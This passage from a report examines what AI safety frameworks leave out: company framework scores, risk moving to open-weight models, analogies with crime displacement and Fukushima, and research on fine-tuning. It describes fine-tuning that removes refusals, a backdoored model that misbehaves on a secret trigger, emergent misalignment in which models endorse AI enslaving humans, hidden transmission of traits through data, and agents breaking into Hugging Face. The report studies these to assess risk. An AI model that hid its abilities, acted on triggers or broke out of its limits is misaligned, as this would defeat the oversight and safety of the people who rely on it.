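A score on this criterion measures whether a document gives reasons that an outsider could check, not how much risk lies in the excluded area. If two companies with the same models and safeguards both leave out manipulation, the danger is the same, but a company that cites research and named experts will score far higher than one that gives no reasons. No company published estimates of probability and severity for the scenarios it had analysed, so readers can't compare the included risks with the excluded ones. Including a risk also does not guarantee much protection, since the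 median score for measures against loss of control was 6%.

The scores are also based on what companies promise, whether or not they follow through. SaferAI points out that xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that normally contains them. Smaller developers may also make ambitious promises more easily because they face less pressure to keep them.

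### Risks that nobody has listed

Companies did even worse on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. To score well, a company would have to commit to a pre-release process for discovering dangers it has not already named, and explain why the people involved have enough time, access and expertise. Nine of the twelve companies scored 0%, and none scored above 10%.

Amazon got its 10% for a remark that its red-teamers are critical in "surfacing early insights into emerging critical capabilities". The remark shows some awareness that testers may come across new dangers, but it doesn't commit anyone to looking for them. Companies can't improve much on this criterion by copying one another, because even the best of them has done very little.

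In the first version of its framework, from 2023, OpenAI set up a workstream for identifying and adding new categories of risk, and admitted that its existing list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". SaferAI says OpenAI would have scored higher if version 2 had kept this emphasis.

The lack of a search matters most for risks that the drafters never considered. If a risk is not on the list, the framework requires no test for it, so nothing can trigger a safeguard. The company could follow its framework perfectly and not learn of the danger until someone was harmed. A search might miss the risk too, but it would give the company some chance of adding it to the framework before then. Kaplan and Garrick proposed an "other" category for lists of reactor accidents for a similar purpose.

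Listed risks can change too. The reviewers give the example of a model that handles much longer inputs and so performs new tasks better without extra training. This might make it more dangerous in an area the company already covers, in a way that existing tests don't detect.

SaferAI separately scored the search for new risks after release, where Meta did much better, with 63%. Meta described periodic workshops and threat-modelling exercises, and was willing to add "entirely new risk domains" to its assessments, though it did not say how often it would run the exercises. Nine companies scored 10% or less. A search after release is useful for a model the company can still update or withdraw, but much less so for an open-weight one.

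### Requirements, requests and permissions

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined how strongly version 2 of OpenAI's framework pushes the company towards each action, on a scale that rises from "allows" through "encourages" and "requests" to "demands". They compared the framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the literature into 24 categories.

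They found that the framework requests some evaluation in three categories and some research in another three. In the other 18, it merely allows OpenAI to evaluate the risk. Coverage can be incomplete even within a category. For example, the framework requests tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, but not with lethal autonomous weapons or high-yield explosives, which belong to the same category.

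The study's headline figure is that OpenAI gives low priority to evaluating 21 of the 24 categories. The figure counts every category equally, including toxic content, environmental harm and the welfare of AI systems, but OpenAI wrote the framework only for particular kinds of severe harm. The figure is a fair measure of how narrow the framework is, but it doesn't show that 21 comparable dangers have gone untested, or that OpenAI ignores them in its other policies.

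Coggins and colleagues also concluded that the framework doesn't require any evaluation. They argue that it is materially just a PDF file, and that OpenAI's chief executive can bypass the evaluations it describes. Almost any voluntary policy would fail by that standard, so the finding doesn't show whether OpenAI's is weaker than its competitors'. They also concluded that the framework encourages the release of models with "Medium" capability for severe harm, because OpenAI removed that level from the text. That is a lot to infer from the removal of a label that OpenAI says played no operational part in its work.

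The analysis is more useful on who makes the decisions. SaferAI scored OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group at 90% as a source of advice to management. Coggins and colleagues stress that OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members, can reject its recommendations and can decide without it, subject to oversight by a board committee. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second matters more for exclusions because the group decides when it is doubtful whether the framework applies to a model.

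### Grading the whole company

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades companies on much more than their frameworks. It covers nine companies, including four that SaferAI did not score, and uses 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected public evidence and survey answers up to 3 June. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains that matched their expertise, each deciding how much weight to give the indicators. The institute averaged their grades.

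Anthropic came first overall with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In the safety frameworks domain, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. The institute used SaferAI's indicators for this domain but had its own experts do the grading. Anthropic's B- doesn't conflict with its 34%, because the two reviews graded different versions of its framework on different scales.

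The index is useful here because it covers some of the areas that frameworks leave out. This edition added an indicator for military use, and the index also considers whether companies protect their safeguards from fine-tuning and how they monitor models used internally. But the institute publishes only an average grade for each domain, so readers cannot tell how a company did on any one of these. The institute also relies mainly on public information and cannot verify what companies say. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

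The panel criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning promises to pause development unilaterally. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), saw this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable alternative in place. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment after the Future of Life Institute published its *AI Safety Index* (2025) in December 2025, yet the panel graded its framework above the C+ it had received in that index. The panel may have thought other parts of the new framework made up for the dropped commitment, or the higher grade may reflect a new panel member. Outsiders can't tell which, because the individual grades are confidential.

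### Scores for superseded frameworks

SaferAI scored several frameworks that companies have since revised, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's and version 3.0 of Google's. Meta's framework did not mention loss of control when SaferAI scored it but does now, so its 25% score for coverage is probably too low today. OpenAI still uses the version of its Preparedness Framework that SaferAI scored.

A rewrite can also make it harder to see why a company left something out. xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks during SaferAI's study, and the reviewers found weaker commitments in each without a clear justification. In February 2025, for example, xAI committed to having outside teams test its safeguards. In August it said only that it "may" give such teams unredacted versions of its publications. Anthropic handled its 2026 rewrite better in this respect by explaining at length why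 it had changed its mind.

SaferAI also keeps separate ratings of company frameworks online and last updated them in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Those ratings are a better guide to SaferAI's current view of a company than the December figures, which are now useful mainly as a detailed record of how companies justified their exclusions in 2025.

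## Why excluded areas might hold more or less of the severe risk

Most companies explain little about the risks they exclude, so outsiders need another way to judge how large those risks are. There are general reasons to expect excluded areas to hold more of the severe risk than covered ones, and other reasons to expect them to hold less. Some of these reasons concern inherent risk (before safeguards) and others concern residual risk (after safeguards), so an exclusion that seems sensible given an area's inherent risk can still be alarming given its residual risk.

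### Reasons to expect more risk outside

A developer can set a useful threshold only for a danger it knows how to test for, so frameworks tend to leave out dangers without good tests. OpenAI explicitly tracks only risks it can measure. This approach can exclude severe risks, because the most severe harms are rare or have never happened, which leaves little data for building a test. SaferAI adds, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, that advanced models might conceal dangerous abilities or get round restrictions on their use. Loss of control may therefore become harder to measure as the danger grows. But a scenario can also be hard to test because it is far-fetched, so the difficulty alone is not enough to judge whether an excluded risk is serious.

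People who want to misuse AI can also choose which model to use, and they have good reason to prefer one that nobody monitors. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, made this point about attackers at a security conference in August 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Safeguards on covered models may therefore move some attacks to open-weight models instead of preventing them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers may also be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, which are harder to probe directly because their developers monitor them.

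Exemptions may also reflect bargaining power. Armed forces, governments and large developers are better placed than most to obtain them, and they control some of the most powerful systems. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over decisions about how much risk society should accept, and have used a supposed arms race with China to justify lower safety standards for military AI. The paper contrasts this with the view of Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, that experts in a democracy should estimate risks and leave others to decide what is acceptable.

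Some exemptions result from limits on legislators' authority rather than from bargaining. EU legislators had little power over national security, and American states cannot regulate federal operations. An exemption that nobody lobbied for can still be dangerous, but it is not evidence that a powerful actor wanted to escape scrutiny.

The most direct reason for concern is that some excluded settings combine strong models with weak safeguards. Examples include open-weight models and the "helpful-only" versions that companies use internally. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts the best open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the closed frontier, and describes them as easier to attack, with less-studied defences. OpenAI rated a model's cyber ability Critical in September 2026. If the lag holds, open models could match that ability between about March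 and September 2027.

Content filters and bans on abusive users help to protect closed models, but they don't work on downloaded copies of a model. According to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, removing harmful subjects from the training data may hold up better against tampering, but the techniques available at the time were immature.

Not everyone can use the strongest open-weight models, however, because running and fine-tuning the largest ones takes a lot of computing power and expertise. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore expects the risk of misuse at the frontier to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. This reduces the number of potential attackers but leaves some of the most capable. Other exclusions, such as a small company's weak chatbot, don't fit the pattern.

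### Reasons to expect less risk outside

Drafters often exclude things because they consider them relatively safe. California's legislators left out smaller companies behind the frontier, and OpenAI normally requires no new safeguards for altered versions of models it has already found to be weak. If drafters can rank dangers even somewhat better than chance, the areas they cover will tend to hold more inherent risk than the areas they leave out. But a ranking can go out of date, as California's compute threshold did when powerful models began to fall below it.

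Other rules may also cover what a framework or AI law leaves out. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that military systems already have safety-engineering standards, such as the US Defense Department's MIL-STD-882, which defines thresholds for acceptable risk. They complain that AI developers are replacing established methods with vaguer ones. The risk left by the military exemption therefore depends partly on whether armed forces hold AI to their existing standards.

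A narrow scope can also be the best use of scarce staff. Few people can design a credible test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, and a company that gave two dozen categories of risk equal attention would probably test all of them badly. Concentrating on the worst known dangers should reduce total risk if the company has identified them correctly. But as this work reduces the risk inside the scope, a larger share of the remaining risk lies outside it.

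Finally, surprising incidents attract attention. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, critics saw it as confirmation that AI developers needed more regulation, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Another case of a user tricking a chatbot into giving bad advice would have received little coverage. If people hear mostly about failures that nobody planned for, they will overestimate how much of the danger comes from such failures.

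This last point concerns what people believe about excluded areas, not how safe those areas are. Publicity may make them safer indirectly, by prompting developers to extend their rules, as OpenAI did with its monitoring after the break-in. There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because outsiders may never hear of a failure inside a company.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how these effects interact. Suppose that, before anyone applies safeguards, covered areas carry a 1.0% chance of catastrophe each year and excluded areas carry 0.2%. The total is 1.2%, ignoring the tiny chance of catastrophes in both areas in the same year, and excluded areas hold one sixth of it (0.2 ÷ 1.2).

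The developers then introduce safeguards that cut the covered risk by 90%, to 0.1%. Total risk falls to 0.3%, and the excluded share rises to two thirds (0.2 ÷ 0.3), although nothing in the excluded areas has changed.

Now suppose that some attackers respond to the safeguards by moving to the excluded areas, and that a quarter of the 0.9 percentage points of risk the safeguards prevented reappears there. This adds 0.225 points and raises the risk in the excluded areas to 0.425%, which is about 81% of the new total of 0.525%.

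| Situation (all figures invented) | Covered risk | Excluded risk | Total risk | Excluded share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 1.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 17% |
| Safeguards work and no risk moves | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 67% |
| A quarter of the prevented risk moves | 0.1% | 0.425% | 0.525% | 81% |
| All the prevented risk moves | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 92% |

Even after a quarter of the prevented risk has moved, total risk is less than half its original level. Excluded areas can therefore hold a large share of the remaining risk because the safeguards work, so a large share does not by itself show that the drafters chose the wrong scope.

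Bad drafting would also leave a large share of the risk outside the scope. If the drafters had covered the 0.2% area and ignored the 1.0% area, the same safeguards would have left 0.02% inside the scope and 1.0% outside it. The total would be 1.02%, more than three times the 0.3% left by the better scope, and 98% of it would be in the excluded area. To judge the drafting, we would need to know how the inherent risk was divided between the two areas, or how much total risk a different scope would have left.

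The share of residual risk is more useful for deciding what to do next. If a quarter of the prevented risk moves, halving the excluded risk would remove about 0.21 percentage points, while halving the covered risk again would remove about 0.05. If both would take similar resources, the next safeguard should go to the excluded areas, even though the drafters were right to start with the covered ones.

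The example also assumes that an attacker is equally dangerous before and after moving. An attacker who had to settle for a weaker model would probably be less dangerous, which would make total risk lower than the table shows. Total risk would exceed 1.2% only if the attackers who moved became more dangerous after moving, perhaps because they found a way of working that nobody could detect.

Only risk from people who can choose their tools is likely to move in this way. A misaligned model inside one company does not go elsewhere when the company improves its monitoring. If half of the prevented risk came from misuse and half from misalignment, half of the misuse risk would have to move for a quarter of all the prevented risk to move.

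### What crime prevention suggests about displacement

Criminologists have studied for decades whether crime moves when it becomes harder to commit, an effect they call displacement. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that tried to prevent crime by changing the situations in which it occurs. Displacement appeared in 26% of the 574 checks for side effects in those evaluations. In 27% the opposite happened, and crime also fell in places, at times or against targets that the project did not cover.

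The 26% is the proportion of checks that found signs of displacement, so it isn't comparable to the quarter in the worked example, which is the proportion of prevented harm that moved. A smaller group of 13 studies is more relevant because it allowed Guerette and Bowers to compare the amount of crime that moved with the amount prevented. Where crime did move to other places, the increase there was on average smaller than the reduction the project had achieved.

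The figures are also approximate. Reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1* recommends treating the results as a general guide. Nearly half of the checks were for movement to another place. Far fewer were for a change of method, which may be the closer parallel to switching AI models, and 22% of those found such a change.

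*The Evidence on Displacement*, the centre's summary of the research, gives several reasons why offenders often don't move: they know only certain places and techniques, learning new ones takes effort, and many commit a crime only because it is easy. When New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines in the early 1990s, robberies and other crimes there fell, and there was no evidence that robbers switched to banks. Career criminals and people who want money are more likely to look for another opportunity than people who steal on impulse.

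Motive also seems to matter in a large experiment in Bogotá. *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) found that more policing and city services on selected streets mostly pushed crime onto neighbouring ones. Property crime moved most readily. In a 2019 version, Blattman and colleagues ruled out a fall in total crime of more than 2–3%, but found signs of a 5% citywide fall in homicide and rape. They suggest that crimes with a sustained motive move more easily than crimes of passion. But results vary even within one country. *Hot spots policing in a high-crime environment*, an experiment in Medellín, found no displacement and estimated that car thefts fell by about 11% citywide.

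Terrorists are a closer match for the attackers AI developers fear most, because they plan ahead and can pursue the same goal in several ways. Enders and Sandler (1993) analysed transnational attacks from 1968 to 1988 and found that metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations. According to the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, the substitution was one for one, so the number of incidents did not fall. This resembles the last row of the table, where all the risk prevented in one place moves elsewhere.

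The early evidence on AI suggests that some misuse is moving from closed models to open-weight ones. Cybersecurity Dive reported that threat groups were turning to open-weight models to avoid the safeguards on closed ones. But the security company Check Point, in *The Agentic Era Arrives*, calls criminals' attempts to run their own models "aspirational but limited". In February 2026, Google described underground services that claimed to have independent models but relied on jailbroken commercial ones. Lawfare reports that a hacker who attacked at least 14 companies used closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but adds that open models are speeding up the work of experts.

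Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, none involved Fable or Mythos, which Anthropic says have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. Attackers may have chosen the less protected models, or the ones they already knew. Either way, Anthropic's policy covered the models they used, so the cases are weak evidence that attackers move into excluded areas. Anthropic also can't observe anyone who left its service for a downloaded model.

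The comparison with ordinary crime fails in several ways, and most of them make the findings too reassuring about AI:

- **Distance:** A burglar who moves to an unfamiliar neighbourhood faces extra risk and effort. A person can download an open-weight model from anywhere, although using the largest ones still takes skill and equipment.
- **Motivation:** The crime studies include many opportunists who give up easily. Someone trying to build a biological weapon has a strong motive and may be willing to spend months finding another tool.
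- **Uncertainty:** Crime sometimes falls outside a project because offenders don't know where the extra protection ends. Attackers can easily find out which models they can run without supervision.
- **Numbers:** A city benefits if nine burglars in ten give up. With catastrophic misuse, the one attacker who moves may be the one who matters.

Displacement can also go unnoticed. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that offenders may move to places where no data is available or switch to crimes that are harder to detect. Someone who switched to running a model on a private computer would be doing both.

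### What Fukushima suggests about assumed limits

Engineers design a nuclear plant to withstand a defined set of conditions, known as its design basis. More extreme conditions are outside the design basis, much as a model or harm can be outside the scope of an AI framework. The Fukushima Daiichi disaster of March 2011 involved such conditions.

At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake and the tsunami it caused both significantly exceeded what the original design assumed. *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a 2015 report by the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), found no indication that the shaking had affected the main safety features, because the engineers had allowed generous margins for earthquakes. They had left no comparable margin for flooding, and the water knocked out equipment that the operators needed for power and cooling. The fuel in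 three reactors melted, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

The earthquake and the tsunami both exceeded the assumed limits, but only the flooding overwhelmed the plant. This is an argument for leaving a margin below each AI capability threshold, in case the threshold is too high.

Fukushima also gives reason to doubt that drafters exclude only what is unlikely. In 1990, Japan's regulators explicitly ruled out the need to consider a prolonged loss of AC power, according to the civilian-led Independent Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident. The original estimates of earthquakes and tsunamis relied mainly on historical records. Japanese scientists did not consider a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Fukushima credible, although similar geological settings elsewhere had produced earthquakes that large within the previous few decades.

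According to the IAEA, the plant's operator, TEPCO, had a trial calculation that produced flood levels similar to those of 2011, using a model that a government research body had proposed in 2002. TEPCO was still evaluating the matter when the tsunami struck and had taken no additional precautions in response. World Nuclear News' *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'* reports that the company had known since 2006 that flooding could cut off the plant's power.

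Critics of AI rules worry about negotiated exemptions like one that a parliamentary inquiry found in nuclear regulation. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports that the regulator told operators they need not consider a complete loss of AC power because it was improbable, then asked them to write the report justifying this. The inquiry called the regulator's relationship with TEPCO "regulatory capture".

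Concentrating on listed requirements also had a drawback. Ten years after the disaster, a review by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident concluded that the operators had made meeting the requirements their goal and believed that doing so had achieved safety. An AI developer could make the same mistake by treating passing every test in its framework as proof that a model was safe.

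The accident also shows a weakness in the worked example, which adds covered and excluded risk as if they were separate. The flood at Fukushima disabled three layers of protection at once, including systems designed for accidents within the plant's limits. An excluded event could likewise disable an AI developer's safeguards. For example, if an insider outside the scope of the developer's security plan stole a model, the filters against covered misuse would no longer help.

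But Fukushima alone can't show how often excluded risks turn out to be serious. Investigators studied it because it went wrong, and if a plant can withstand everything in its design basis, its worst accidents will almost by definition come from events outside that basis. Nobody has counted how many exclusions at other plants never caused harm. The same earthquake and tsunami affected four other nuclear plants on the coast to varying degrees, and all their operating reactors shut down safely.

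Unlike a tsunami, an attacker may deliberately target the least protected model, so excluded areas could be more dangerous for AI than for nuclear power. Geologists can also estimate the danger from past earthquakes around the world, while AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes.

Nuclear regulators can correct a mistake at plants that are already running. Japan created a new regulator in 2012, and its rules took effect in 2013. They strengthened protection against a single event disabling every safety system, including through new assessments of earthquakes and tsunamis. An AI regulator could impose new duties on the developer of an open-weight model, but it could not add safeguards to copies people had already downloaded.

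## Experiments on fine-tuned models, open weights and agents

Experiments can measure whether a particular model becomes more dangerous when further training, open release of its weights or use in a team of agents takes it outside the scope of the rules.

Modifying a model can make it more likely to comply with harmful requests or more capable of carrying them out. A model that stops refusing requests about pathogens is no more capable in biology than before. Compliance and capability need separate measurements, because a model that readily complies but has little capability is not much use to an attacker.

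### Refusals after a little more training

The best-known early result comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They gave 330 harmful instructions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat, then fine-tuned both models and repeated the test. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that scored 5.

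After training on 100 openly harmful examples, the rate rose from 1.8% to 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 80.0% for Llama-2. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on only ten examples, for less than $0.20, raised its rate to 88.8%.

Harmless training data also weakened the models' refusals, though by less. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned on Alpaca, a popular collection of ordinary instructions, the rate of harmful responses rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. This finding matters more for the rules on modifiers, because most companies that fine-tune a model mean no harm and use far too little computing power to acquire a developer's duties under the EU Act. They could weaken a model's safeguards without noticing, and nobody would be required to check for this.

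Mixing safety examples into the Alpaca data brought GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate down to about 20%, still well above its level before fine-tuning. A duty to test altered copies would help with such accidents, but it might not catch someone who wanted to deceive the tester. Qi and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to misbehave only when a request contained a secret trigger. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% on the ordinary test and 63.3% with the trigger.

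Both models are now very old, and the test measured whether a model complied, not whether its answer would have helped anyone cause serious harm.

### Harm that nobody asked for

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves when a user asks for nothing harmful. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. They asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, and some recommended violence or said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, while the newer GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time after fine-tuning.

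Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment. It differs from the loss of refusals that Qi and colleagues measured, because the models trained on insecure code usually still refused explicitly harmful requests. A tester who checked only for refusals could therefore pass a model that had become misaligned in other ways. Training on secure code did not have the same effect, and training on the same insecure code did not either when the user in the training examples had asked for it, for example to teach a class. This suggests the model learned something about the intent behind the answers as well as their content.

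The effect is less general than the first results implied. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open-weight models, training each on secure and insecure code and comparing the two versions on 240 prompts. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became more misaligned in both training runs: DeepSeek-V3.1, by 3.1 and 4.4 points on a 10-point scale, and Qwen3-235B, by 1.0 and 1.2 points. Three others did so in one run out of two.

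Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment usually appeared late in training, after the model had learned most of its task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided a detectable effect while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. Betley and colleagues had earlier concluded from a smaller Qwen model that stopping early would not be enough. Stopping early may also hide the problem. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), an appendix to Schreiber and Goldstein's study shows that early stopping removed the misalignment from one model but only suppressed its expression in another. The same paper reports that three other fixes reduced misalignment, but some of it still appeared in response to triggers, including harmless prompts.

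Such fixes work only if the person training the model wants it to be safe, so they could greatly reduce accidents by ordinary companies but would not stop an attacker.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison so far, covering eight open-weight models, 13 training datasets and eight kinds of bad behaviour. It measures how much the rate of bad behaviour rises after fine-tuning, as a share of the largest possible rise. If a model misbehaved in 20% of answers before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards, its score would be 0.5, or (0.6 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.2).

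Averaged over all the datasets and behaviours, the scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Six models scored between about 0.2 and 0.6. The two newest, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, scored lowest, possibly because developers have made recent models more robust. However, Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the training method left much of it untouched, so its near-zero score may be due more to the method than to the model's robustness. Ministral's high score may partly reflect a loss of ability, since the model also did worse on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions.

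Domingues and colleagues found no clear link with model size, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found a strong one. The choice of training data probably explains part of the difference. Schreiber and Goldstein relied mainly on insecure code. In the models that Domingues and colleagues tested, which had at most 70 billion parameters, insecure code produced no misaligned answers on the eight questions that most studies use, while other datasets had large effects.

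Narrow training had the least effect on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, the harms that company frameworks focus on most. No model's average shift there exceeded 0.176. Deception rose in every model, and by 0.425 in Gemma-4-31B, which looked fairly safe overall. Among pairs of altered models that scored the same on the eight usual questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour, so a tester who relies on a single score can miss an important change.

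Domingues and colleagues also trained models on the same prompts with good answers, and those models scored close to zero. This is more reassuring than the 2023 Alpaca result, though the two studies measured different things. Fine-tuning does not have to make a model worse, and the content of the training answers seems to matter a great deal.

However, the content that matters may not be visible. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 that generated sequences of numbers. Researchers removed sequences containing numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. A distilled copy of a weak model can therefore inherit misalignment even if it is no more capable than the original, but OpenAI's exemption for such copies depends only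 on capability.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of its own open model

None of these studies shows how much an altered model could actually help an attacker. OpenAI tried to find out before it released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing and to do as well as possible at biology and hacking.

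Refusals fell to nearly zero, with no loss of general ability. On one set of biological threat questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered one scored above OpenAI's approximate baseline for human experts. Testing only the released model would have badly understated what someone could get from a copy by altering it.

The change in ability was smaller. The altered model did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It also scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on every internal biology test except one, where it was one point ahead. OpenAI had rated o3 below its High threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered gpt-oss had not reached High in either biology or cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

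Hacking ability hardly changed. The original model had never refused OpenAI's hacking tests, so removing refusals made no difference, and the extra training improved its scores by less than the margin of error. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon. Every model scored zero in simulated networks unless it received hints.

This is the clearest case of a modification that removed refusals but added little dangerous ability. But a test on which every score is zero cannot detect small improvements, and the result is a poor guide to newer models. In AISI's 2026 tests, two OpenAI models found a way through a simulated network, which suggests that a future open model could start with much greater ability.

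Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with three existing open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most biology tests, at least one of them scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. The altered version generally scored highest, and in tests by the non-profit SecureBio it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to biological risk but would not significantly advance what open models could do.

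OpenAI did not give its rivals' models the same treatment, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. Correcting this would make gpt-oss look like a smaller addition to existing risk, but open models as a group would look more dangerous. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk as well, because small additions can accumulate.

The company had an interest in the results, which contributed to its decision to release the model. Still, it tested the condition that matters for open weights, and few developers have published anything comparable. It also had a larger budget and better training methods than most attackers could manage, but its training dataset was fairly small, and someone with better data or tools might get further.

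### How far open models lag behind

How much an altered open model can do depends partly on how far it starts behind the best closed models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that open models lagged by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gave a range of 6 to 12 months, citing studies from 2024. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gave the same range.

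The gap between open and closed models can be shorter in a particular field. In SecureBio's tests, the altered gpt-oss scored about the same as o3, which OpenAI had released roughly four months earlier. This is only one comparison between two models from the same company, but it measures one of the abilities of greatest concern in safety frameworks. A general lag of a year would offer little reassurance if open models caught up in biology within four months.

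### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

A developer that cannot stop people from retraining its model could try to ensure the model never learns dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They removed training documents containing terms linked to biological threats, about 8–9% of the total in the strictest version. The models trained on filtered data did poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons and showed no loss in unrelated areas.

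The filtered models also resisted relearning the knowledge during up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of relevant text. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within several hundred steps. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or found by a search tool. A filtered model that shows little dangerous knowledge in a test without tools could therefore be more useful to an attacker once it has web access.

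The number of steps also makes the protection sound stronger than it is. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that 10,000 steps on a model of this size would cost about $50 in computing. An attacker would also need suitable text and some skill, which may be bigger obstacles than the money.

Maiwald and colleagues ran their own test on models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Developers usually release such models openly, and some could help people design dangerous pathogens. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering worked better in larger models. As model size increased, models trained on the filtered data improved only 36% as much as those trained on unfiltered data at predicting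 how mutations affect viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins.

Further training on the missing data then restored almost all of the lost performance, using $47 to $79 of computing in the most expensive case. The cost rose with model size, so it might be higher for the largest language models, but $79 would not stop anyone who could afford to run one. In this study, filtering was moderately effective against someone who uses a model as released, but weak against someone who has the right data and is willing to retrain it.

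*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went further than filtering by suppressing medical knowledge throughout the main training. Restoring that knowledge in a 1-billion-parameter model took more than 20 times as much further training as it did after filtering alone. If the same ratio applied to the model in *Deep Ignorance*, an attacker's cost would rise from about $50 to $1,000. That might put off a casual user, but not the well-resourced teams that several frameworks address.

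OpenAI filtered harmful material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues expected the model to do worse at biology than o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way, but it did no worse. This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment because the two models differ in other ways, but it suggests that reducing the relevant text achieves little if plenty remains.

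### Teams of agents with a common goal

The studies described so far altered the model. Agent experiments can keep the model the same and vary only how many copies work together. Developers have mostly tested agents one at a time, so even when a single agent does well, the behaviour of a team remains untested.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked five of Anthropic's Claude models to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A single agent did all the work in one condition, while in the other a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model.

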